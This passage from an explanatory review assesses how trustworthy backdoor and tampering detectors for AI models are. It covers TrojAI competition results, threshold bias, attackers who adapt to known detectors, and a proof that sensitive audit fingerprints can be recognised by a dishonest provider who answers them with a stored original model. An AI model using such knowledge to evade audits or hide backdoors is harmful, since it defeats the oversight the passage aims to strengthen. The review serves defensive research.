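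Sanna attributes the failure to features that differ greatly between models, which he or she identified by dividing each feature's standard deviation across the six models by its mean. Two measures of output variation were among the least stable features, with ratios of 0.90 for the spread of output sizes and 0.83 for the variation in delays. The order of an agent's steps and the steps' dependence on one another changed much less. Sanna acknowledges that some of the instability in timing may come from the providers' servers rather than from the models.

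Training on records from all six models accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 89.8%. Telling the classifier which model had produced each record raised it to 90.6%. A majority vote among the six separate classifiers reached only 62.8%, because for any given record most of the classifiers had been trained on a different model's records. None of these results covers a model missing from the training data or an attacker who tries to evade the classifier.

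Sanna also calculates the daily results of such a detector at a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 1% of them backdoored. It would catch about 93 backdoored sessions and miss 7, but it would also flag 703 harmless ones.

Changes much smaller than switching to a new language model can cause false alarms. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flags a model that scores higher than every clean model in a comparison group. If the group has k models and a new clean model comes from the same training recipe, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(k + 1). This calculation may not hold if the recipe differs. When the experimenters changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the detector flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both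 false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models in that run. However, zero false alarms among six models is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%, and the experimenters designed the correction after seeing the errors.

Detection rates also depend on the kind of data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two methods of finding poisoned medical images, one that looks for the direction of greatest variance and one that splits activations into clusters. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate on a set of chest images, but 0.545 in another configuration, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering found none of the poisoned images in that configuration, so the combined score was only as good as the variance score.

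### Choices made by the detector's designers

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the test results will overstate accuracy. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, a detector that assigns scores at random averages about 62% accuracy at its best threshold. With 100 of each, it averages 54%. The bias from the threshold alone is modest in a large experiment and can't explain DistScan's 97.0% accuracy. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also tested DistScan with thresholds chosen from clean models only, which is closer to what a defender could do.

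Choosing the best of many statistics, layers or settings can inflate reported detection results. The AUROC of a random score on ten clean and ten backdoored models has a standard deviation of about 0.13. If researchers try 20 independent random scores and report the best, its AUROC will be about 0.75 on average. They can avoid this by making every choice on one set of models and reporting results from another.

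Comparisons with rival detectors also depend on how those detectors are set up. Dey and Islam first used an existing detector, SPECTRE, to delete the 2,728 most suspicious images in the whole training set, and it found 23.3% of the poisoned ones. When they deleted the same number from only the class that held nearly all the poisoned images, it found 80.5%. SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, so ranking all the images together was the wrong way to use it. Similarly, a nearest-neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from an image model that had not been trained on the labels.

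Designers also choose the test attacks, and tend to choose ones that fit the detector's assumptions. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) search for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign most images of one class to another. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. They tested the method mainly on triggers too faint for people to notice, and say it isn't meant for visible objects such as a pair of glasses. A high detection rate on faint triggers is therefore not evidence that the method would catch visible ones.

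### Blind competitions

In a competition, someone other than the detector's designers can choose the test models. The largest such effort was TrojAI, a research programme that the American intelligence agency IARPA started in 2020. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the standards institute NIST and its partners trained a collection of clean and backdoored models for each round and published some of them. Teams used these to develop a detector, then submitted it as a sealed program. NIST ran it without an internet connection on models the team had never seen, and held back a further set to check whether teams were adapting to the test through repeated submissions.

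The table shows AUROC in five of the rounds for three teams that tried to reconstruct the trigger, arguably the programme's most successful approach. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
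| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

These results are better evidence than a designer's own test, and many of them are good. They also show a limit of AUROC, which doesn't measure how accurate a detector's probabilities are. Indiana's detector in August 2020 and SRI's in February 2024 both had an AUROC of 0.71. NIST also measured cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% gets about 0.69. SRI's detector got 0.65 and Indiana's got 6.19, so Indiana's often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. The programme later made AUROC its main measure, partly because teams were spending so much time adjusting their probabilities.

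The sealed test exposed detectors that had memorised the published models. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published models and badly on the hidden ones. The teams studied did no better on the regular test than on the reserve models, so they had apparently not learned the test. But many detectors worked well on only one round's models. One team's December 2020 submissions, for example, did well on that round's models and poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021.

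The programme also found that clean models can behave as if they had backdoors. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and report that they often caused false positives. Any detector that looks for this behaviour may flag the same clean model, so adding a second detector helps less than one would expect from the earlier figure of 27%.

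Even a blind test covers only some attacks. In the round with large language models, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams each had a detector with an AUROC of 1.00, but when the evaluators later tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, but it matters because a trigger that works half the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05.

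Xiang and colleagues objected in 2020 that TrojAI let teams learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, which a real buyer would not have. Later TrojAI rounds supplied fewer examples, in some cases only one model of each kind. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes another competition, which included a separate track for evasive backdoors.

### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows how a detector works can adapt the attack. In Dey and Islam's experiments, the audit type that did best against a fixed attack was the first to fail when the attacker chose which labels to change with the audit in mind. This attacker made only limited use of that knowledge, so a more thorough one might do better.

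API audits have a similar weakness. The owner of an image classifier hosted by another company can use fingerprint images to check it for tampering, because their labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model. But a dishonest provider that recognises these images can answer them with a stored copy of the original model.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* proves that the more sensitive the fingerprints are, the easier they must be to recognise. Let s(x) be the probability that the input x gets a different label after a change to the model, drawn at random from some range of possible changes. Let F(x) be the probability that a random fingerprint is x, and G(x) the probability that a random ordinary input is x. The gap Δ is the average of s for fingerprints minus its average for ordinary inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of fingerprints that a recogniser flags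 and the share of ordinary inputs that it lets through. Guessing gives 1/2. The theorem states that the best possible recogniser has a balanced accuracy of at least

(1 + |Δ|)/2

The proof takes four steps for a positive gap:

1. Written as a sum over all inputs, Δ = Σ s(x)[F(x) − G(x)].
2. Since s(x) is always between 0 and 1, replacing it with 1 wherever F(x) exceeds G(x), and with 0 everywhere else, cannot reduce the sum. If the new sum is V, then V ≥ Δ.
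3. A recogniser that flags exactly the inputs for which F(x) exceeds G(x) has a flagging rate for fingerprints that is V higher than its rate for ordinary inputs.
4. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + V)/2, which is at least (1 + Δ)/2.

If the gap is negative, exchanging F and G gives the same result.

The experiments covered five ways of making fingerprints and nine combinations of network and dataset, with 30 altered models for each combination. The changes included fine-tuning, backdoors, quantisation and pruning. The table's last column gives the number of queries the owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels, once the provider filters out the fingerprints it recognises.

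| Input | Labels changed by tampering | Gap Δ | Guaranteed balanced accuracy | Queries needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 0.423 | 71.1% | At least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.387 | 69.3% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.223 | 61.1% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.137 | 56.9% | 2,589 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.059 | 52.9% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | – | – | 221 |

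SDBF relies directly on output variance. It looks for images that give a low value of

Var(z) − λ‖z‖

where z contains the classifier's highest logits (ten of them in this experiment), ‖z‖ is their overall size and λ sets the balance. Low variance means that ten labels are nearly tied, much like the first tokens of a B3IT border input. Against a provider that doesn't filter, the owner would need only about 28 of these images to see ten changes.

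A provider that knew which method the owner used could recognise the fingerprints far better than the theorem guarantees. The average AUROC was at least 0.989 for every method, and the recogniser detected every SDBF fingerprint with no false alarms. In 135,000 trials, no SDBF image both escaped the filter and revealed tampering. By the small-sample rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/135,000, or 0.0022%. The figure of 708,000 queries comes from this upper limit. All five methods became less efficient than sending ordinary images.

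Rarity is less of a problem for a provider filtering out fingerprints than for a defender looking for backdoors. The provider wrongly filtered about 1.2% of ordinary images, which may well outnumber the fingerprints it received. But a false alarm does the provider almost no harm, because the customer still gets the original model's answer.

SSF was among the easiest to recognise despite having the smallest gap, so a small gap does not guarantee secrecy. The way an image was made can leave other traces. The researchers also tried to design fingerprints that looked more like ordinary images. Recognition fell to 60.5%, but tampering changed only 7.2% of these fingerprints' labels, hardly more than for ordinary images.

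Filtering sometimes failed. When the provider had prepared for MiSentry but the owner used PublicCheck, the owner needed 66 queries, compared with 221 using ordinary images. Keeping the method secret can therefore help, although a provider that prepared for several methods still recognised most fingerprints.

The experiments used only image classifiers that return a label, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of input. It therefore also applies to the prompts in ESF and RESF and to B3IT's border inputs, wherever tampering is more likely to change the answers to these inputs than the answers to ordinary prompts. The detection rates for these methods are based on the assumption that the provider doesn't look for audits. RUT is less exposed to this problem because it uses ordinary user questions.

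### What to report

Anyone who publishes a detection rate should state:

- the power and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, alongside any AUROC;
- how many independent clean and bad models the test included, with confidence limits for both rates;
- how many detectors, layers and settings the researchers tried, and on which models they made their choice;
- who chose the attacks, how reliably the triggers worked, and which attacks the detector missed;
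- the results on models, training recipes or providers that played no part in the detector's development;
- the share of alarms that would be correct at a realistic base rate, and the chance of a false alarm over a year of use;
- what the attacker knew about the detector, and how well it worked against one who knew everything except its secret keys or queries.
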